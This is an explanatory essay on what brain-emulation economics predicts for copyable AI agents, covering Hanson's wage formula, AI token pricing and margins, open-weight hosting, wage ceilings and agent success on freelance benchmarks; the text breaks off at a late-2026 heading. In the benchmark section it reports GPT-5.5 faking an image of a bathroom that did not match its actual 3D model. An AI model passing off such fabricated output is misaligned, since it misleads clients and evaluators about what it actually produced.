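# What the economics of brain emulation predicts about copyable AI agents

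## What is an emulation economy, and why compare it with AI agents?

A brain emulation, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation economy is an imagined economy in which ems do most of the work. Since the 1990s a few writers, chiefly the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, have used ordinary economic theory to work out what ems would earn, who would copy them, how fast they would think and who would hold power in such an economy. The subject has become more practical now that companies run many copies of AI agents, which are also software workers. These agents are not emulated people, so whether a prediction about ems applies to them depends largely on whether it rests on copying alone or also needs the worker to be human.

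According to Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, making an em would take fast parallel computers, a very fine scan of a brain, and a good enough account of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Engineers would then rebuild the brain in software, cell by cell, with the original connections. If the cell descriptions are accurate, the emulation should respond as the original brain did, even if nobody knows how the brain thinks. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to "porting" a program, which a programmer can move to a new machine without understanding it, as long as she understands the language it uses.

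### Why copying matters more than intelligence

Hanson's argument works even if an em is no cleverer than the person it was copied from. It starts from the fact that factories make machines quickly, while people take decades to grow up and train. Hanson told his audience that a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than he did with 500. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he called human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy and noted that rich countries pay about two-thirds of all income directly as wages.

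Ems would end that shortage because factories could produce trained workers. Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Training would also cost less per worker, because an employer could train a few ems intensively and copy the best. He told Gizmodo that one good lawyer could become a billion good lawyers. Hanson thought an economy that now doubles in about 15 years might then double in a month or less. He stressed that this forecast does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves and requires only that machines can do most mental tasks about as well as people.

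In the 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who already exists as an em, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her possessions, spouse and job, while the copy would have all her skills and memories but otherwise start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she has no feelings either way about having more of herself around, so her decision depends only on whether the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether it could earn enough as a contract lawyer to cover some minimum standard of living. If she expects wages well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy must begin life in debt for its own brain and body.

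Hanson argues that it hardly matters if many lawyers refuse such an offer, because the few who accept can keep accepting. Wages for contract lawyers fall towards the lowest that any of these ems will take, and copies of that em become a large fraction of all contract lawyers. In a footnote, he added that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow artificial intelligence that dealt little with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer".

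### A short history of the literature

Hanson published the essay in the magazine *Extropy* after nine years in AI research, which had given him the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be harder than copying one. The essay already contains most of the ideas in his later work: rapid copying, falling wages, and selection among ems for values that suit the new conditions.

A 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that brain emulation might be feasible by mid-century. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) examined how copies of the same person would behave towards one another, which Hanson had discussed only briefly. Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion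 for the group's aims. He thought such groups might override human values, but might also make global agreements easier to enforce.

The fullest treatment is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and expanded in 2018), which assumes that ems are cheap to make and applies standard results from physics, computer science and economics to work out what the rest of their world would be like. The book is a conditional forecast, and where the evidence left a detail open, Hanson chose the most likely value or the one that was simplest to analyse. The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, complained on Econlib (2016) that the whole analysis tacitly treats ems as "just as human as you or me". His objection to the book's account of ems is philosophical, but it is also a practical warning for anyone who wants to apply the book's conclusions to AI agents.

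### Premises and predictions

Five premises carry most of the argument.

1. Copying is cheap. Given blank hardware, an operator can load an existing em into it, so the population can grow as fast as factories build hardware and somebody finds the money.
2. Copies work as well as the original. A new em has exactly the same memories and mental habits, and its experiences diverge only from that moment on.
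3. Minds are too opaque to redesign. An em is a black box that an employer can use or leave alone. In his 2012 talk Hanson ruled out lifting the musical part from one mind, mixing parts of several, or merging two copies that have drifted apart; the book allows a limited set of tweaks.
4. Markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Hanson picked this case because he thinks economists predict best there, and said that he was not arguing against regulation.
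5. Ems have wants and can hold property. Programmers can write desires into a program, Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, whereas ems inherit theirs. The contract lawyer weighs an offer, earns wages and takes on debt.

The legal part of the fifth premise is less definite than the rest. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson left open whether machine workers would be illegal, enslaved, or free minds who rent their bodies and face eviction if they fall behind on rent. He thought his conclusions about human wages and investment income would hold in any of these cases.

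From the premises Hanson derives a long list of predictions, which he condensed for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. The main ones, with the book's details added, are these:

- Wages fall until they barely cover the cost of keeping an em running.
- Speed is for sale, since an em that thinks twice as fast costs about twice as much to run, and typical ems run about 1,000 times faster than humans.
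- Competition selects for capable ems who are willing to work hard for low pay and who value life even when it is hard or short.
- Most ems are spurs, copies that do one short task and then end or retire.
- Copies of somewhere between a few hundred and a thousand original humans do most of the work.
- Firms, cities and clans, the last being Hanson's word for all the copies of one person, go on competing without any one power in control of the world.
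- Humans can no longer live on wages, and live on their investments instead.

Hanson gave a reason to apply these predictions to other kinds of machine. In the 2012 talk, he sorted the predictions by the assumption each one needs. Some would hold in any large, rich future. The largest group, he said, follows from robots being easy to copy, where a robot is any digital, factory-made substitute for most of what people do at work. Only the rest need emulation in particular, because ems remember being human and still gossip, argue and fall in love. *What fully automated firms will look like*, a recent essay about companies staffed by AI, starts from the same idea without ems. It argues that people who focus on how smart each AI will be overlook the consequences of AIs being digital and therefore easy to copy.

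### How a language-model agent exists

To build a language-model agent, a developer first trains a neural network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a vast body of text. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how further training then steers the network towards outputs that human raters prefer or that fit a set of written principles. The resulting numbers are called weights. From here on, a model means a trained AI system fixed by its weights, of which any number of copies can run. Running a model is called inference.

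An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task history. A thousand instances of one model have the same weights but differ in their context, the text that each can currently read, including its instructions and its work so far. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* describes context as a "working memory", separate from the material used in training. Anthropic's current leading models can hold up to a million tokens of context. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* puts a million tokens at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall decline as the context fills.

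An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a search engine or a word processor, and takes many steps towards a goal. It can also start other instances, called subagents, to do parts of the task. According to Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest models on sale, a single lead agent coordinated more than a thousand subagents in testing.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, including reasoning tokens. If an instance reads a 30,000-word contract once and writes 3,000 words in all, it reads about 40,000 tokens and writes about 4,000, which costs 48 cents. A real agent usually costs more than this because it rereads the whole history at each step, although Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text cached from earlier requests.

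Now suppose a company has a thousand supplier contracts to check. It starts a thousand instances of a legal-work agent, each with the same instructions, the same playbook of terms the company will accept, and one of the contracts. With Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, for instance, the model marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and sends whatever needs approval to the right person. A thousand contracts is a modest number for this kind of work. Harvey's *How AI Is Transforming Contract Review Software* advertises projects of up to 100,000 documents. When the work is done, the instances end, and the company keeps the table of results and pays the bill.

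### Which premises carry over

| Premise | The em contract lawyer | The legal-work agent | Shared at first sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | A copy needs a new artificial brain, and no schooling | A new instance needs only computer time | Yes |
| Copies work as well as the original | Each copy has her full skill and memory | Each instance has the same weights | Yes, though the original is not a complete lawyer |
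| Minds are too opaque to redesign | Employers can make only small tweaks | Developers understand the model poorly, yet retrain it at will | Half: opaque, but open to change |
| Markets are competitive and lightly regulated | Assumed, to make prediction easier | Several large companies sell rival products | Partly |
| Workers have wants and can hold property | She can refuse, borrow and own | It owns nothing and draws no wage; its wants are in dispute | No for property; unsettled for wants |

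The second row needs the most care. An em of a competent lawyer can do a lawyer's whole job from the start, because the original could, but a model may not be able to. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 413 expert-written research questions in American law, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every required criterion and its citations checked out. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. It is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so the figure probably understates what agents can do now. Agents do have an advantage over human lawyers on cost. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of a legal-agent framework, puts the tokens for one matter at $0.81, against an estimated $4,399 for 12.6 hours of a human lawyer's time. Neither figure includes the review that a lawyer must still give the agent's draft,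 so for now the thousand instances are closer to a source of first drafts than to a thousand lawyers.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies are competing with one another. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build a product for lawyers. That market looks contested, but it has far fewer suppliers of minds than Hanson envisioned. He expected almost all wages to approach hardware cost once about 1,000 scanned humans, and as many useful mental tweaks, were available.

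The third and fifth premises go together for ems, but for AI agents one can hold without the other. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what goals a trained model pursues, so AI agents are opaque too. But designers can, in principle, choose an agent's preferences flexibly, while an employer of ems could only pick a different person. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether today's models have settled preferences at all. Some experiments find choices that fit a consistent set of preferences, but other researchers dispute that those preferences are stable.

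In Hanson's story, the contract lawyer could decline the offer she was given. Copying finally stops at her minimum, the income below which a copy's life would not be worth living. The legal-work agent gets no such offer, and the customer decides how many instances to start based on the price of the tokens.

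## Does the price of an AI agent's work fall to the cost of running it?

Hanson's forecast for em pay follows from supply and demand. Suppose that the hardware for one em lawyer costs $10 an hour to rent and power, and that clients pay lawyers $100 an hour. Another copy would earn $90 an hour more than it costs, which the copy and whoever funds it could split, so somebody will make one. Each new copy needs clients, so lawyers must charge slightly less to keep everyone busy. Making another copy is still profitable at $60 an hour, and even at $20. Copying stops only when another copy would earn no more than the cost of its hardware plus whatever minimum the em insists on. Economists call this kind of wage Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until workers earn barely enough to live on.

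As Shulman described it, people will keep making copies as long as hardware rents for less than a skilled em can earn. The copies need hardware, so rents rise while wages fall, until the two are equal. An em could therefore earn exactly what its hardware costs while hardware is expensive, and then the owners of the hardware would collect most of the value of the em's work.

### Hanson's wage formula

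In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described in words where the wage for each type of job would settle. In symbols:

w = h + T/N + m

Here w is the yearly wage, h is the yearly cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, and N is the number of trained copies that share this cost. The last term, m, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

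In a hypothetical case, if hardware costs $5,000 a year per copy and training costs $2 million, then 100,000 copies who each work for a year must earn $20 apiece to cover the training. With only 100 copies, each must earn $20,000 to cover it, four times the cost of the hardware. Wages should therefore be close to the hardware cost in common jobs and well above it in rare specialisms.

The term m is there because a single trained em has no rival. If only one em knows how to negotiate ship leases, it can charge nearly as much as the next-best negotiator is worth to the client. A second em will pay for the same training only if it expects to earn something when competing with the first.

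Hanson's prediction assumes that factories can make large numbers of em computers quickly. It also depends on variety among workers. In *The Age of Em*, he estimated that with about 1,000 scanned people and as many useful mental tweaks, almost all wages would be within a factor of four of hardware cost.

### When the worker earns nothing

A company that uses an AI agent for legal work pays for tokens, and the money goes to whoever controls the weights. The agent receives none of it and cannot hold out for more. The equivalent of an em's wage is therefore the price the company pays, and the question is how much that price exceeds the compute cost of the work (the markup).

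AI agents have no minimum wage, so their work should be cheaper than em work. An em lawyer's minimum wage may keep her pay somewhat above the cost of her hardware, but a seller of AI work can profit from starting another instance at any price above the cost of compute.

However, a developer that controls a model's weights can keep the price above the cost of compute. An em lawyer can't protect her wage by refusing to be copied, because some other em will agree to be copied and do the work for less. An instance of a closed model can't undercut anyone, because its developer decides how much work to sell and at what price. If a task costs $12 in compute, and customers would buy a million such tasks at $40 or two million at $20, the developer earns $28 million at the higher price and $16 million at the lower one. It will charge $40, and a million tasks that customers value above their compute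 cost will go undone. A rival with an equally good model could win those customers by charging $20, or take the developer's existing customers by charging $35, so the markup depends on how many good substitutes customers have.

Hanson suggested in 1994 that the economics of training brain emulations (ems) could resemble the economics of software. A family of copies might sell its labour for well above the cost of making another copy, to recover what it had spent on training, and might centralise its decisions about copying so that no member could undercut the rest. Shulman's 2010 paper considers the people who pay to improve an em. If the improved em copied itself as much as it could, it would rapidly drive its own wage down to subsistence, and its funders would capture little of the improvement's value. Patents and copyrights might help, but Shulman expected the temptation to pirate ems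 to be unprecedented, because em labour would be a much greater fraction of business costs than any software is today. A superorganism wouldn't need courts to prevent excess copying, because its members share the same aims and would all refrain from it.

An AI developer can restrain copying much more easily than an em family could, because it needs only good security for its weights and not the loyalty of its instances. This control is worth little if the model's work sells at compute cost, and a great deal if it sells for several times that. Hanson made a related point about ems, telling io9 that supply and demand determines the price of an em's work but not whether the em is a slave or a free citizen, and that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence.

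### The bill for one long task

Suppose an agent has to check whether a company that is up for sale has breached any of its loan agreements. It takes 200 steps. At an average step it rereads 90,000 tokens of instructions and earlier work, reads 10,000 tokens of new material and writes 2,500 tokens, including its reasoning. It drops old material as it goes, so that its context never fills up. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2, and leaving out any charge for storing text in the cache, the bill looks like this:

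| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached text, reread | 18 million | $0.20 | $3.60 |
| New text, read | 2 million | $8 | $16.00 |
| Text written | 0.5 million | $40 | $20.00 |
| Total | 20.5 million | | $39.60 |

Half the money pays for the 2% of tokens that the agent writes. If Anthropic charged the full reading price for cached text, the same task would cost $180. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that prices for different kinds of token typically follow the computing resources each kind uses. A model reads new text in a single pass, writes its answer one token at a time, and can reuse cached text without processing it again.

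The share of the bill that covers compute depends on the seller's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For an AI company, those costs are mostly computers. If the gross margin is g, the compute cost is the price times (1 − g), and the price is 1/(1 − g) times the compute cost. Compute accounts for $23.76 of the $39.60 task at a 40% margin and $11.88 at a 70% margin, where the customer pays about 3.3 times the compute cost. Hanson's factor of four corresponds to a gross margin of 75%.

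This calculation is approximate because a company-wide margin averages over subscriptions, discounted contracts and sales at list price, and the margin on one model may be well above or below that average.

### What the AI companies' margins have been

The Information, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, reported that Anthropic's gross margin was negative 94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Hanson's formula doesn't allow for this, since an em who earned half its hardware rent would soon lose the hardware. AI companies could sell below cost because investors made up the difference. By December 2025, Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% for that year. OpenAI's margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as its spending on servers grew faster than its revenue.

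Anthropic published better figures on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a public share sale. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that the compute costs include training new models, so the ratio of the two figures is not a gross margin. But even if all of that compute had gone to serving customers, 52% of revenue would have been left over.

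Before the filing became public, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the same quarter at about 44%. That now looks too low, unless direct costs other than compute were at least about 8% of revenue. The headline of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure but does not specify the kind of margin. If 85% was the gross margin for the quarter, serving customers accounted for only about $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion. The loan-agreement task would then use less than $6 of compute, and its price would be nearly seven times the cost.

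| Company and period | Figure | Source | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | −94% gross margin | The Information | 0.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% gross margin, expected in December | The Information | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 44% gross margin, estimated before the filing | PitchBook | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 52% of revenue left after all compute, training included | Tully | at least 2.1, counting compute alone |
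| OpenAI, 2024 | 40% gross margin | The Information | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% gross margin | The Information | 1.5 |

All the multiples in the table are within Hanson's factor of four, though the last Anthropic figure is a minimum, so the true value could be outside that range. Anthropic's trend is the opposite of what simple copying predicts. Its price rose from about half of cost to at least twice cost between 2024 and mid-2026, while its sales grew greatly.

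OpenAI's operating losses are a poor guide to its markups, because they include training, research and staff as well as the cost of serving customers. A company can make money on every task and still lose billions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported on the third quarter of 2026, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put the operating loss for that quarter at more than $10.9 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI accounts obtained by reporters that show 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. At a gross margin of 33%, serving customers would account for less than $9 billion of those costs.

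AI differs most from Hanson's formula in its training costs. He could treat T/N as small because the cost of training one em lawyer might be spread over a billion copies. Epoch AI estimates, from The Information's reports, that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training in 2025. To cover both from that year's sales, Anthropic would have had to charge about 2.5 times its inference cost, a gross margin of 60%. Some of the markup therefore pays for training, though these figures don't show how much of that cost a developer can recover before a better model appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11%, so little of the markup was left as profit.

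### When anyone can host the model

The owner of a closed model can refuse to let anyone else run it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can sell its work. Hanson expected something similar among ems. He told io9 that most would guard against the theft of their minds, but some would become "open source ems", which anyone could copy and use for any work. A company that hosts an open-weight model pays nothing towards its training, so its costs don't include T/N. The price of an open-weight model's work should therefore be the most likely to fall to the cost of compute.

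Demirer and colleagues studied this market using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through one connection. The number of hosting companies that had appeared on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the newcomers sold open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten hosts. Most closed models had a single seller, usually the model's developer. When a closed model had several sellers, they charged almost the same price because contracts typically require it.

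Hosts also changed the prices of open-weight models more often, with a 10.5% chance of a change in any given week, weighted by use, against 0.9% for closed models. Closed models mostly kept their launch price, and their successors often launched at a similar price, though Claude Fable 5.2 recently launched at 20% less than its predecessor. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same score on a combined intelligence test, after allowing for differences such as age and developer.

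The price drops by 87% once one seller loses control of the copies, but markups explain only part of that difference, so it supports Hanson less strongly than it first seems to. The drop means that closed models cost more than seven times as much as open ones. If Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was 40%, its prices were on average only 1.7 times its costs. If the hosts of open-weight models sold at cost, then either closed models with the same test scores cost over four times as much to run, or Anthropic's list prices had a much higher margin than its business as a whole, or both. The test scores may also miss some of what closed models do better, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Most tokens on OpenRouter still came from closed models, so many customers evidently thought them worth the extra money or distrusted the alternatives.

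Competition among hosts of the same open-weight model is also weaker than the theory suggests. Demirer and colleagues found "unexpectedly large" price differences between hosts offering identical weights. Hosts that produced tokens faster tended to charge more, and some may have offered slightly different versions, with a shorter context or less precise arithmetic. The study's preferred estimate is that a host charging 10% more than its rivals would lose only a little over 10% of its sales in the short run, whereas in a textbook market for a standard product it would lose nearly all its customers. Demirer and colleagues caution that they could not fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. Their data are also a year old, and OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young software firms, which probably compare prices more carefully than most.

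Developers who publish their weights can also charge a markup. Epoch AI took figures from the share-sale documents of two Chinese developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax had $53 million in revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $38 million on inference. Z.ai had $27 million in revenue in the first half of that year and spent $9 million on inference. These totals cover everything the companies sell, so they do not measure the markup on tokens alone, but they show that a developer can publish its weights and still take in more than it spends on inference.

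Open-weight hosting therefore supports a weaker version of Hanson's prediction. Free copying brings in many sellers and makes the work much cheaper, but prices have not converged on the cost of compute. Closed models better match what Hanson wrote about software pricing in 1994. Demirer and colleagues counted only ten developers of closed models, unchanged since April 2025, compared with the 1,000 scanned people in Hanson's estimate.

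### Do the owners of scarce chips take the surplus?

All these markups are measured from what an AI company pays for compute, which may include another company's profit. Suppose the loan-agreement task uses $11.88 of compute, on chips that rent for $4 an hour but cost their owner $2 an hour to buy, house and power. Half of the $11.88 is then surplus for the chips' owner. Shulman described this situation, in which copying drives up the price of computing. It cannot last if factories can make computers quickly, as Hanson's condition requires, because high rents would lead manufacturers to build more until the surplus disappeared.

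AI companies pay large sums for hardware. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers in 2025 went to Microsoft, as did close to half of its total costs. Tully counts $630 billion in seven infrastructure contracts that Anthropic has signed with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. None of these figures separates what the suppliers spent on buildings, chips and electricity from what they gained because computing was scarce. OpenAI's falling margin in 2025 is equally consistent with suppliers taking a growing share and with OpenAI using more computing for each dollar of sales.

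Anthropic is taking over some of the suppliers' role. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and according to Tully, Anthropic will in some cases buy this equipment itself and have other companies only run the centre. The Information has also reported talks between Anthropic and Samsung about making a custom chip. A developer might take either step to secure supply, but if suppliers' profits are high, it might also want those profits for itself.

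The contracts could also push prices down. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay for about 70% of the $630 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic would have idle computers that it still had to pay for. Running one more task on them would add little to its costs, so selling that task below its full compute cost would be better than leaving the machines unused. Customers would then pay less for AI work than h in Hanson's formula, and the owners of the hardware would still collect their rent.

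## Does the cost of running an AI agent cap human wages?

When an employer gets the same result from a person or an AI agent and doesn't care which does the work, it has no reason to pay the person more than it would pay for the agent. The agent's price therefore caps human wages for that work. The cap includes any markup the seller charges, so a higher markup lets people who compete with the agent earn more.

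The price of one attempt understates the cost of a finished task, because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which. If an employer checks every attempt and tries again after each failure, an acceptable result costs on average:

ceiling = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose the loan-agreement task would take a person eight hours. Each attempt by the AI agent costs $39.60, checking it costs another $25, and 60% of attempts are good enough. A finished task then costs $64.60 / 0.6, or about $108, which is about $13.50 for each hour the person would have worked.

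| Version of the example | Cost per finished task | Per hour of a person's time |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $108 | $13.50 |
| 90% of attempts succeed | $72 | $9.00 |
| 10% of attempts succeed | $646 | $80.80 |
| The agent costs twice as much | $174 | $21.70 |
| The agent is free | $42 | $5.20 |

Retrying doesn't help if the agent would fail again for the same reason. The employer could instead try the agent once and hire a person if it fails. If the person charges W, this costs $64.60 plus 40% of W on average, which is less than W if W is above $108. The break-even point is the same as with retrying, but people still do 40% of the tasks. If an employer can tell in advance which tasks those are, the agent doesn't limit what people can charge for them.

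### How machines can raise wages and later lower them

Machines have competed with workers for two centuries, and average pay has risen. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a single model to explain both that rise and a later fall in wages. It ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs where people's advantage is smallest, and they take over more jobs as they get cheaper. The jobs complement one another, so better work in one makes the others more valuable. A cheap computer in one job can therefore raise pay in all the jobs people still do.

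In the job at the border, a person and a computer must be equally good value. This gives a formula for the wage:

human wage = human advantage at the border × earnings of a computer

Suppose a computer earns its owner $2 an hour, and people in the border job are ten times as productive, so they earn $20. Computers then become so cheap and plentiful that each earns only $1. The human wage rises to $30 if people have moved to jobs where they are 30 times as productive as a computer, but falls to $12 if they are only 12 times as productive in the best jobs left. Hanson concludes that wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if the human advantage has a limit, but could keep rising if the advantage grows quickly enough without limit.

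The change could come quickly. Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way along the line as in a job one-quarter of the way along. If computer prices also halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

In Hanson's model, all workers can move to whichever jobs remain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) instead divides workers into three groups. Customer-service staff, routine coders and legal clerks compete with AI, so their wages fall as its price falls. Doctors and teachers use AI without competing with it, and their wages rise in line with the economy. The wages of the engineers who build AI rise even more. Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopoly seller of AI slows these changes by charging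 more, so the wages of competing workers fall less, but the economy also produces less.

### Do wages level off or keep falling?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to pay after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing. Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. As computing grows, computers take on every kind of bottleneck work, because anything that only people could do would eventually hold up growth. People may still do some of it too.

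A worker is then paid the value of the computing she saves. If replacing an hour of her work takes 100 units of computing, and each unit adds 20 cents to output, she earns $20 an hour. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise somebody would replace them. Computing keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

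Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. He imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If setting up the zone raised total output, a competitive economy would already have done it, so the workers must already earn at least as much as they would there. This holds for workers as a whole, but people with particular skills can still lose badly.

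Restrepo and Hanson reach different results because they make different assumptions about computing. In Restrepo's model, doubling computing eventually doubles output, so the value of each unit of computing levels off above zero. Hanson assumes that returns diminish even when all inputs grow together and that computers keep getting cheaper to make, so each computer earns less and less, which lowers wages too. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if workers in the AGI-free zone must compete with AI for land or energy. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

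Scarce inputs of this kind are central to the argument of Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, or a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. If a is 0.6 and AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 60%, and technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive to restore them. If capital also grows tenfold and a and b add up to 1, wages don't change. If a and b add up to only 0.9, because production also needs a fixed amount of land, wages fall by about 21%.

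Barnett thinks faster innovation could well keep wages up for many years. But technology must eventually approach physical limits, and land and energy will still be scarce. In a human economy, if wages fall below subsistence, workers starve, and the smaller workforce pushes wages back up. AGIs might do the same work on less energy than a person needs, which would remove this floor. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on investments, government support or charity.

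If AI counts as capital, the equation implies the opposite, because more capital raises wages. Power looms did the work of weavers, yet wages rose during the industrial era because people still had to run the machines, cheaper goods sold in much larger quantities, and new industries needed staff. Treating AI as capital makes sense as long as some valuable jobs still need people, so it doesn't answer Barnett's case, in which AGI can do every job, including new ones. His long-run forecast has a different weakness. A society that had nearly exhausted technological progress would be so rich that even a tiny share of its income could support a person comfortably, and wages would be a poor guide to how people lived.

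### What can keep pay above the ceiling

Some customers want to be served by a human, and Hanson gives status as one reason. If such jobs keep 5% of income, wages rise with the economy even after computers can do everything else. Restrepo is less sure that this demand will last. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly, never tired and had the skill of the world's best. In his model, AI can still replace workers valued for their human touch, but at greater expense.

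The law can also require a person to do certain work. If a lawyer has to sign off on every contract review, she can charge for signing and taking responsibility, though an agent may still take over the drafting. Barnett expects regulation, and distrust of AI in management and government, to preserve some human work for a time.

A shortage of compute would raise the ceiling on wages, because employers all trying to replace their staff at once would bid up the price of compute. In the example, doubling the agent's price raises the ceiling to $21.70 an hour. Restrepo expects a gradual transition if compute is the limit, because employers automate a task only when they can spare the compute. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, workers may earn high wages until an AI learns the last task that only they could do, and then their wages may drop suddenly.

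A lower wage in dollars may also buy as much as before. If AI halved the price of everything a worker buys, $13.50 would buy as much as $27 does now. But housing and food need land, so they are less likely to become cheap if land runs short.

### How often agents finish paid work

For most of the past year, the main limit on AI competition has been agents' success rate. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours (mean 28.9) and cost a median of $200 (mean $633). Three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

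In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

These scores allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full $150 and a client spent $10 checking the work, an acceptable result would cost about $1,010, well above freelancers' average price. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would cost $387, which is below the average but above the median. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, so agents would undercut freelancers on long, expensive projects first.

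Real clients would probably have to spend more than $10 on checking, because the evaluators, who took about 11 minutes per project, had a professional's finished version for comparison. Checking by AI is cheaper but has been unreliable. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on GPT-5.5's work passed nearly three times as many projects as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to discover that it looked nothing like the picture.

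The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements. This figure cannot serve as the success rate in the formula, which is the share of tasks finished. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round that included Fable 5.2, in which no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

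### The labour market in late 2026

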